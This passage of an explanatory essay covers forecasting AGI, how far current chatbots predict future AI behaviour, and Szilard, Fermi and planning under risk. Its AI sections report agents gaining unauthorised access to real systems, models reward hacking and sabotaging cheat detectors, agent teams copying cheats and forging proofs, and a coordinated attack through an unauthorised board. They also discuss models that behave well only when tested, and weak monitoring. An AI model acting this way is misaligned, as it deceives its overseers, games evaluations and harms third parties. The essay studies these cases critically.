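| Enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | Huge spending on data centres; the amount needed is unknown |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 0.4% | None has stopped progress so far |

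Multiplying ten probabilities gives a small number even when most are fairly high. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds" and discuss two ways it can go wrong.

One mistake is to overlook alternative routes. The atomic bomb had two, uranium-235 and plutonium. If each had independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would have been 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this problem by describing their steps in general terms, without assuming a particular algorithm.

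The other is to forget that the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is easier than people think, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 40% chance. The average for any one step is 50%, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. But the true chance that all five happen is

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 12.6%,

or four times as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem too. They assumed, for example, that companies would build chip factories much faster in a world where AGI was on its way. It is still hard to imagine each step properly. Their 60% for robots assumes that cheap AI can already learn faster than people, and such AI would presumably help to design the robots.

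The steps on learning and cost depended most on the technology of 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI would need new methods to learn skills that take people years of practice. Developers have since made a lot of progress in mathematics and programming, where a model can practise on many problems at once, but much less progress on open-ended work.

To estimate the cost, they used the human brain as a guide and estimated that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. A realistic chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, so matching the brain would take at least 100,000 chips and cost at least $200,000 an hour. They allowed that AGI might need far less computing power than the brain, but still gave this step the lowest probability on the list.

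Price now looks like much less of an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Long tasks cost more than this suggests, because a model also has to read, plan and correct itself. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The step as a whole is still unsettled, because nobody can price work that AI can't yet do.

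Raising the probabilities of the first three steps to 90% each, with the rest unchanged, would raise the total from 0.4% to about 8%. Most of the remaining doubt would concern robots, factories and politics, about which chatbots provide little evidence. Three years without a derailment are also weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If a constant risk of war left a 70% chance of reaching 2043 without one, getting to late 2026 without a war would raise that chance only to about 75%.

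The forecast runs to 2043, about 16 years from now. Even if it proves correct, AI could have enormous effects before then, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a threshold so high that self-driving vehicles could automate every driving job without meeting it.

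## What today's chatbots show about the behaviour of future AI

Someone could correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still not know how it will use those abilities. People who judge this from their experience of chatbots tend to conclude either that superintelligence will be helpful, because chatbots mostly are, or that it will be hostile, because chatbots misbehave.

Today's chatbots provide real evidence for the hopeful view. People who worried about advanced AI used to ask how anyone could tell a machine to rescue their mother from a burning building without first specifying everything they valued. Chatbots interpret such requests correctly. Evan Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, meaning that they mostly have the goals their developers intended. He was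 still very worried about later systems.

Some evidence also supports the gloomy view. AI agents have cheated on tests and broken into other people's computers. If developers can't prevent this in systems they can study as closely as they like, it is reasonable to doubt that they will control systems much cleverer than themselves.

Hesse's causal condition supports either inference only if something that causes today's chatbots to behave as they do will still operate in later systems. Those systems may be trained differently, be more capable, do more without supervision, and work together in large numbers, and a cause that persists through one of these changes may not persist through another.

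### Why current systems behave as they do

| Conduct | Possible cause | Would the cause persist? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives polite, useful answers | It learned from human writing, and developers then rewarded answers that people liked | Probably under similar training; less so if later training rewards only results |
| A chatbot does not try to gain power | It would fail, or has no opportunity | No; greater ability and autonomy would remove this cause |
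| An agent cheats on a programming test | Training rewarded passing tests, whether or not the program worked | Yes, until developers fix the rewards; greater ability makes more cheats possible |
| An agent attacks a real computer | It was working from a false description of its situation | Better models may notice the error, but more autonomy gives them more chances to make it |
| An agent copies another's cheat | The other agent's work makes cheating look acceptable, or shows how to do it | Probably matters more with many copies; depends heavily on training |

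The fourth row describes real incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill that the same outside partner had built. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

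When an agent attacks a real computer because its instructions call the computer a simulation, it shows that a mistake by the people running the agent can cause real harm. The attack doesn't show ill will towards the computer's owner, and the danger of such mistakes will remain whatever goals AI turns out to have. The number of transcripts searched is less reassuring than it seems, because most of them probably gave Claude no chance to do anything similar.

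Training can also link one kind of misbehaviour to others. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code meant to catch cheats. Adding a line to the training instructions saying that the cheating was acceptable broke the link. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post about the work, quotes the researchers, who suspect that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that cheats starts to behave like a bad character in general.

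If one sentence can change how widely a model misbehaves, its conduct doesn't give a forecaster good evidence of a fixed character, whether good or bad. The blogger complains that a fix which depends on wording is no fix at all, and that may be true for a developer who needs a guarantee.

The same research is also direct evidence that a model's behaviour in conversation may not carry over to its work as an agent. After ordinary safety training, some of the models behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as agents. This isn't very surprising, because a chatbot answering a question gains little from cheating, while an agent with tools and a goal can find shortcuts that nobody thought of when training it.

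### One word for different machines

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued that current AI systems provide almost no data about whether AGI will be safe. Ruthenis suggested doing without the word "AI", because it covers both whatever today's training methods produce and a very different kind of system, one that can model the world and plan towards its goals as people do, but much better. Nobody would study the hand-coded opponents in a 2000s shooting game to find out how a language model works, although people call both AI.

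Ruthenis bases the fear of AGI on how people behave. Clever people can plan in secret, deceive others and gain power over them, and people often become bitter enemies over small differences in values. Researchers had given good arguments that language models can't plot in secret like this. Ruthenis accepted these arguments but concluded that language models are not on the way to AGI. On this view, the features that make them safe also limit what they can do.

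The most worrying part of the argument concerns later changes to the design. A researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then change the design to remove some limit on their abilities. The change may also remove the property that made them safe. If everyone still thinks of the new system as a language model with a small improvement, nobody will check whether it is still safe.

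Ruthenis also predicted that language models could grow a thousandfold without gaining real agency or making outstanding scientific discoveries. That prediction has held up badly. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI agents have broken into real computers. These results fit the idea that ability and danger grow together, but they count against the claim that language models would remain limited in both. Ruthenis could reply that the newer systems are no longer just language models, since developers train them in additional ways and give them tools. One reviewer had already complained that it wasn't clear what counted as a language model. Without a definition fixed in advance, people can explain away any surprising result by saying it came from a new kind of system.

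### What the commenters said

Several readers objected that the argument from people is also an analogy, and that it can lead to the opposite conclusion, because people mostly care about one another and haven't destroyed the world. A critic who put the chance of a huge AI catastrophe at 5 to 15% asked what shared mechanism would make both people and future AI scheme. Ruthenis replied that nobody knows how general intelligence works, so generalising from people has about as much support as generalising from language models. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but not to ignore the evidence from language models.

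Another reader imagined a planet worried about an alien invasion. Scientists there catch an animal from the aliens' world, about as clever as a chimpanzee, and find that they can make it follow instructions and summarise novels, with no sign of hidden aims. The reader argued that this would surely be somewhat reassuring. Ruthenis compared it to a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a nearby city, finds it affectionate, and concludes that the city's rulers won't take its land. The reader replied that language models, unlike puppies, can do valuable intellectual work, and that people can still steer them.

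This reader also estimated that the evidence from language models favoured, by about 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1, the hypothesis that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous planning. Someone who had thought this 50% likely should move to between 60% and 67%. That is a modest change, but more than having no data would justify.

The reviewer who asked for a definition agreed that success with present systems doesn't show that alignment is easy. Pessimists worry about an AI that has a hard-to-specify goal, faces high-stakes situations that nobody could rehearse, and is capable enough to make a disastrous mistake. The reviewer thought that no existing system met all these conditions, so the theories that predict disaster later also predict roughly the good conduct we see now. An observation that two theories predict equally well can't favour either, just as uranium ore's failure to explode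 was no evidence about whether a bomb was possible.

But this defence can make a forecast impossible to test. If good conduct only shows that a system is too weak to be dangerous, and bad conduct shows that the danger is real, nothing that present systems do could make the forecaster less worried. The reader with the alien animal asked, "If you haven't started updating yet, when will you start?" Optimists can make the same mistake by treating every incident as a bug that developers will soon fix.

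Forecasters can avoid this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Ruthenis's view would look much weaker if agents carried out original research for months without taking clear opportunities to gain by deceiving people. The hopeful view would look weaker if newer models deceived people more often despite more safety training. Ruthenis later admitted that the phrase "nearly no data" in the essay's title might not have been accurate, and narrowed the main point to a claim that is much easier to defend, that the limits of current systems may not be the limits of AGI.

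### An argument for expecting ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a more detailed version of the pessimistic case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He agrees that chatbots are not ruthless. But he argues that a machine acting at random would never achieve something very difficult, such as founding a company and running it for years, so something must select the right actions.

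Byrnes thinks only two methods work in practice. One is to imitate people, which is how he thinks language models get nearly all of their abilities. They are fairly decent because most of the people they imitate are. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is for the machine to search for whatever actions would achieve a given result. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, tends to produce this. Such systems use any means that work unless someone prevents it. For example, if their training penalises lying, they may learn to lie without getting caught.

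The rest of the argument considers two cases. If language models keep relying on imitation, they can't get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence in another way. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human knowledge, they will have to add the full power of consequentialism. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases, unless someone invents a new way to prevent it.

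He explains why decency wouldn't last by imagining millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. To build up new sciences as people have done, the models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only possible way is to test whether the ideas work. Over time, what the models learned from people would matter less and less.

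A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen. If each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever shapes a model's conduct, the share left from the original training after n rounds is

0.95ⁿ,

which is 60% after ten rounds and 0.6% after a hundred. But one commenter pointed out that developers could include character training in every round. If it made up a tenth of each round, about a tenth of what shapes the model's conduct would always come from character training, however long the process lasted. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough to keep the model decent.

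The same commenter thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep such systems well behaved, at least up to the level of AGI. People also learn from results, and they interpret what they learn through their existing values. Byrnes accepts that people are an exception to his rule, because evolution gave them social instincts, but says nobody knows how to give a machine the equivalent. Another commenter asked whether a system could learn by imitation how people make discoveries, and pick up their restraint too. Byrnes doubts that imitation could teach a model to invent a new field.

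Later developments have most weakened his claim that language models get nearly everything from imitation. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, so the second half of his dilemma matters more. There is some sign that this training has the effect he fears. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. This suggests that the companies saw the training as part of the problem, though it doesn't show that more of it must make models ruthless.

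### The argument from descent

The best reason to think that present evidence applies to future AI is that companies usually build a new model with much the same methods, data and staff as the last one. An engineer can likewise learn a lot about how next year's car will brake from this year's car, even if the new engine is more powerful. One of Ruthenis's critics argued that systems trained on human thought should end up less alien than the older theories assumed, and that slow progress would give developers many chances to correct mistakes.

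Anthropic relies partly on this argument. The contents of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) list the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. Misalignment means that a system's aims differ from those its developers intended. Anthropic also lists the possibility that the argument could fail because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

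An analogy between one generation of AI and the next is stronger than one between today's chatbots and much later systems, but the chance of error grows with each generation. If there is a 95% chance that each generation resembles the one before it in some important respect, the chance that the resemblance survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Developers can improve these odds by examining each generation and correcting any problems they detect, but Cotra doubts that they can reliably detect them. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get the same score as one that always behaved well.

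In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

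The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reasoning matters more to a forecaster than their verdict. If models were safe in July because their training had given them good aims, the same training might keep later models safe. If they were safe because they weren't capable of much harm, that safety will disappear as models become more capable, and their good record is hardly evidence about superintelligence.

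This protection already shows signs of shrinking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. This review dealt with the danger of AI speeding up AI research, and METR had far more access to private data. METR thought it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

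### From one agent to many

Even if we understand one agent well, we may not be able to predict how a group will behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single run of a model. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which any correct program would fail. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could cheat by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

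Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions, with an automatic label showing whether the code had been accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then changed one thing at a time to find the cause.

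| Change | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Lone agent, working as usual | 7% |
| Lone agent told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Cheat in the record labelled accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The labels clearly mattered, so the agents seem to treat acceptance as a kind of permission. But many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected, which suggests that they were also learning how to pass the test. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and the cheat was an example of code that passed.

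Warnings helped if they came early enough. A teammate's warning in the team chat cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% still cheated after the same warning when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The effect carried over to a second problem mainly when the same conversation continued. In that case, 70% of the agents that had earlier encountered an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

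Copying also depended on the model, so the famous 94% describes one model on one kind of task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see one. Vaid warns against ranking companies from this result, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Groups can turn rare misbehaviour into common misbehaviour even if no single agent changes much. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one in a team of 16 does so is

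1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%.

If each of a thousand agents independently has a 0.1% chance of cheating, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the others can see and copy that first cheat, testing agents one at a time will badly underestimate how often the group breaks the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in a Google DeepMind study, a cheat arose without help among 100 agents that were working on mathematical proofs and had been told not to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. According to tbreak, a technology site, the group had honestly solved 37 problems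 and then produced false proofs for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, by checking the false proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

Incidents outside experiments are harder to interpret. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on another company's computers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may therefore have been more willing to cheat than the average agent. Vaid avoided this problem in the experiments by deciding which agents saw the cheat.

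### How far an observation should move a forecast

A forecaster who sees a present system do something striking can work through these steps:

1. Describe the observation exactly, including which system did it, in what setting, how often, and compared with what.
2. State the forecast just as exactly.
3. List the possible causes of the conduct, and the evidence for each.
4. Ask whether each cause would survive different training, greater ability, more autonomy and many copies acting together.
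5. Estimate how probable the observation would be if the forecast were true, and how probable if it were false. Multiply the odds on the forecast by the ratio of the two.
6. Say what further observation would change the answer.

Vaid's main result is that gpt-5.6-luna agents, forbidden to cheat on programming tests, did so 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study were runs of this model, so the large total number of agents makes the figures precise but provides little evidence about other models.

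Suppose we forecast that in 2028 most teams of programming agents will copy an accepted cheat unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The likely causes are that the accepted cheat makes cheating seem permitted and gives agents a ready-made method. Both need only a shared record, which many future teams will have. Running more copies of an agent would give a cheat more places to start, and more autonomy would probably leave it undetected for longer. Greater ability could make cheating more or less common, since better agents might find more cheats or be better at recognising a faulty test. Different training could remove the effect, because Claude Opus 5.5 didn't show it.

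The numbers in step 5 are judgements. Suppose a result like Vaid's would be 60% likely if the forecast were true and 20% likely if it were false, a ratio of 3. Someone who initially gave the forecast a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 3 gives 9 to 7, or about 56%.

The result is only weak evidence that superintelligence will be hostile to people. Agents can copy an accepted shortcut without hostility, so the result would be nearly as likely if that forecast were false. If the result's probability is 55% when the forecast is true and 50% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, and someone who started at 10% should move only to about 11%.

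For the first forecast, the most useful next step would be to repeat the experiment on newer models from several companies, with work other than programming. If most of them reported the faulty test, as Claude did, the 56% should fall a long way. Repeating the experiment would hardly help with the second forecast. It would be better to look for agents that harm people when nothing in their instructions, rewards or teammates' work encourages it.

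## How probable a breakthrough must be before planning is justified

Even a well-reasoned probability isn't enough to decide whether to act. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and put the chance at 10%. Rabi objected to the word "remote" but did not dispute the figure, saying that he would get excited if a doctor gave him the same chance of dying of pneumonia.

The story comes from Szilard, who was in the room and recorded it on tape about twenty years later. In his version, the "remote possibility" was that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi added that "of course" people could then make a chain reaction, so both were 10% likely. Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb has "of course perhaps", which would mean Fermi also doubted that a chain reaction would follow from the neutrons, making it less than 10% likely.

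Fermi did not estimate the chance of a bomb in either version. If a chain reaction had a 10% chance, and someone then had a 20% chance of turning it into a bomb during the coming war, the danger Rabi had in mind would have had a probability of 2%.

### Whether 10% was a poor estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's estimate of 10% was much too low. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he argues that physicists already knew enough to expect a chain reaction by default, and that only some new physical fact could have made it impossible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the senior sceptic and would have said "one percent" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky admits that this may be unkind to Fermi, who was famously good at estimation.

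Szilard had a physical reason to expect neutrons, because the fragments of a split nucleus have too many of them. But a fragment can also reduce the surplus by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, and nobody had yet looked for free neutrons. Fermi himself had suggested in Washington that the fragments might emit neutrons, so 10% looks low as the probability that they emit any at all. It looks fairer for a chain reaction, which also needed enough neutrons to replace those lost on the way. Fermi was also soon running an experiment to look for the neutrons, which fits badly with Yudkowsky's suspicion.

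Fermi's choice of words was a bigger problem than his number. People use "remote possibility" for both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and a listener can easily take it to mean the matter needs no more thought. Once Fermi gave a figure, Rabi could compare it with a risk that everyone takes seriously.

Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking all the necessary precautions. Fermi's approach suits a scientist deciding what to assert, and Szilard's suits someone deciding what to prepare for. One person can follow both by telling colleagues that a chain reaction is unlikely but not publishing the measurements. Szilard's approach needs a limit, however, because some precautions are far more burdensome than others.

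### Weighing the loss against the cost

Preparation is worth paying for when

p × L × s > C,

where p is the probability of the event, L the loss it would cause if nobody prepared, s the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing. The break-even probability is therefore C / (L × s).

As an invented example based on 1939, suppose a German atomic bomb would cost the United States and its allies $50 billion, a little over half of what Americans produced in a year. (Any such figure puts a crude price on lives.) A full bomb programme would cost $2 billion, as the real one eventually did, and avert 20% of the loss. A small committee that pays for a few experiments would cost $100,000 and avert 0.1% of the loss.

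| Probability of a German bomb | Average loss averted by the programme | Worth $2 billion? | Average loss averted by the committee | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | No | $5,000 | No |
| 1% | $100 million | No | $500,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $1 billion | No | $5 million | Yes |
| 20% | $2 billion | Breaks even | $10 million | Yes |
| 50% | $5 billion | Yes | $25 million | Yes |

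The committee breaks even at a 0.2% probability of a breakthrough, compared with 20% for the programme. On these figures, Rabi was right that a 10% probability was enough to justify doing something, but it would not have justified building factories.

Errors in the estimated cost matter as much as errors in the probability. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that in late 1942 Vannevar Bush expected the bomb project to cost $400 million. At that cost, the programme in the example would break even at a probability of 4% instead of 20%, so a planner who believed Bush's figure and put the chance of a German bomb at 10% would have approved the programme by mistake. Bush thought success very likely by then, so a better cost estimate might not have changed his mind.

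The share s is the hardest quantity to estimate. It can be negative, because preparing for a rival's weapon can mean building it first, which gives other countries a reason to build one too. Wellerstein says that Szilard, Bohr and Bush all worried during the war about a nuclear arms race.

### What a cheap measurement is worth

An experiment can be worth far more than the committee's 0.1%, because its result can change a much larger later decision. Suppose the probability of a German bomb is 10%, and an experiment has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 40% and otherwise lowers it to zero. At 10%, the programme would cost more than the expected losses it averts. If the probability rose to 40%, the programme would avert $4 billion in expected losses for $2 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth $500 million, so nobody should pay more than that for the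 experiment.

If even the most alarming result could raise the probability only to 15%, the programme still wouldn't be worth its cost, and the experiment would have no value for this decision. Before paying for a measurement, a planner should ask whether any possible result would change the decision.

The real experiment cost very little. Szilard asked some wealthy friends for money, but they wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, wrote him a cheque for $2,000. He rented a gram of radium, had a block of beryllium sent from England, and got permission to work at Columbia for three months. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to see the neutrons. The Columbia physicists then estimated about two neutrons per fission. As Weart explains, this made a chain reaction look only barely possible, but it was still enough to justify the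 next experiment.

### A delay in publication

Szilard also wanted physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany. In March 1939, he and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. The plan required little sacrifice, and physicists could reverse it at any time by having the papers printed.

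But the plan needed nearly everyone to take part. Fermi disliked secrecy and went along only because he was outvoted. Bohr doubted it would work but agreed to help. British physicists promised their support, and an American group also studying fission agreed to hold back future papers, but Joliot's team in Paris refused.

The French had several reasons. Szilard had written to Joliot in February and said a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. The plan also seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Then an American news service wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already found the neutrons the French had just announced, so the discovery no longer seemed to be secret.

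On 22 April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Weart found that this publication prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. By then the Columbia group had also decided to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results and concluded they were no longer secret, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

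Secrecy worked better the following year, when the war had made physicists more willing to accept it. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described how to make what we now call plutonium. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, without help from the government.

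### What Szilard's foresight achieved

Grace studied Szilard because people often cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, summarises her findings. Szilard correctly foresaw the chain reaction, a bomb thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and the part such a bomb might play in the war with Germany, but his actions had much less effect than such accurate predictions warranted.

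Szilard's 1934 patent achieved almost nothing. He said he assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret, while Wellerstein thinks he mainly hoped to interest the British authorities and get money for research. Grace concludes that it achieved neither aim. British officials had good reason to be unimpressed, because the patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". On this view, his years of thinking helped only in 1939, when he saw at once what fission might mean.

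Grace judges that his efforts at secrecy were more successful and probably slowed the German project somewhat. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The most important result that American physicists withheld may have been Anderson and Fermi's measurement of graphite. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it could have kept German physicists from giving up on graphite reactors.

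Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the German graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American graphite, mainly because it contained more boron. The Germans were therefore right that their graphite was impractical. They could still have learned from the American paper that purer graphite was worth looking for, but making it would also have required purer coke, and their supply from America had stopped in January 1940.

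The letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed led to an advisory committee, which did little. Wellerstein argues that the turning point was the British report of 1941, which the committee's chairman received and did not pass on. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Vannevar Bush and others directly. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb's timing would have changed much if nobody had written to Roosevelt, though he calls this speculative.

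In terms of the planning rule, Szilard was right about the probability and the loss, but few of the actions he could take would have prevented much of the loss. He lacked money, a permanent post and authority over other laboratories. Bush had all of these and could turn a small research effort into a bomb programme. The contrast shows that a correct warning can fail because nobody is able to act on it. This is only one case, however, and Ord (2022) warns against treating the history of the bomb as a map, since the same process might turn out differently a second time.

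### Huge losses and tiny probabilities

The planning rule has an obvious weakness, which is that a large enough loss will justify any cost at any probability above zero. The philosopher Blaise Pascal used an infinite reward to argue that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a version that Yudkowsky invented, in which the stakes are finite. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If the number is 10³⁰ and the chance that he can do it is 10⁻²⁰, the expected loss is 10¹⁰ lives, which is more than the number of people now alive, so you should pay under the rule.

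One reply is that the probability should fall as the threat grows, because the mugger can name a large number as easily as a small one. If the probability falls in proportion to the loss, p × L stays the same however many lives he mentions. But this reply works only for claims made without evidence. A bomb's destructiveness, for example, is no reason to lower the estimated probability of a chain reaction.

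Yudkowsky refuses on practical grounds to multiply tiny probabilities by huge losses. He argues that several dangers already have moderate probabilities and equally large stakes, so the remote ones can wait. He also warns that anyone who reacted to every 0.01% chance of disaster would find dozens of them and have no effort left for a more likely one.

However, Yudkowsky thinks a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities is even worse when combined with habits that make probabilities look tiny. For example, someone could list everything that had to go right for Szilard to make a difference, leave out the alternative routes, and multiply the probabilities. Or they could judge him by the record of everyone who has believed that the world's survival was in their hands. Either method would produce a probability small enough to ignore. Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning that would doom a planet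 that really was in danger, and this combination would. He therefore reads the story about Fermi as a lesson about estimating the probability properly, since 10% is not tiny.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* applies the same point to artificial intelligence. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction usually put the probability at something like 10% or 50%, and we act on such probabilities all the time. For example, if a library gives away ice cream on one unknown day a week, it is reasonable to drop in and check. The writer doesn't believe there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. This is the right way to disagree, because it addresses the evidence for the probability rather than the size of the loss.

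One difficulty with Yudkowsky's position is that it relies heavily on taking physical theory at face value, but chemists and physicists dispute what the theory implies about molecular nanotechnology, his other example. Another is deciding which probabilities are too small to count. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* notes that people have said little about this. The effect of any fixed cut-off also depends on how finely someone divides a danger. A planner who ignores everything below 0.1% would act on a 1% risk of a new epidemic, but ignore the same risk if an expert split it into twenty separate diseases at 0.05% each.

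Suppose a $2 billion programme has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster and every dollar helps equally. Each $2,000 contribution then adds only one chance in ten million of preventing it. Yudkowsky doesn't count such a contribution as a Pascalian wager, because the programme as a whole has a good chance of working.

### The price of a false alarm

Most warnings about a 10% risk will look mistaken afterwards, even if the estimate was right. If someone warns about ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens. Listeners may then pay less attention to the next warning. Suppose this lowers the share of the loss that the programme can avert in the 1939 example from 20% to 15%. The break-even probability then rises from 20% to about 27%.

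Warnings also use up money and attention, and they can encourage what they are meant to prevent. For example, rivals can learn from a public warning that a weapon may be possible. These drawbacks justify stating exactly how likely a danger is and asking for reversible steps first, but they don't justify waiting until the danger is certain.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently had to decide how to treat mirror bacteria, a danger that may be decades away. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. In nature, DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed, but a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Chemists already make some mirror molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell, and building even an ordinary cell from scratch is a major challenge.

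In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. According to *Policy Forum* (2024), a summary of the article, they had at first doubted that the bacteria could pose a large risk. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than they feared. They also asked other scientists to check their findings, and thought that restraint would do little harm to useful research.

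They had no mirror bacterium to test, so they reasoned from ordinary biology. Enzymes that copy and break down natural DNA don't work on the mirror form. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off the usual defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It would struggle to digest most natural food, but some bacteria live on simple molecules that have no handedness.

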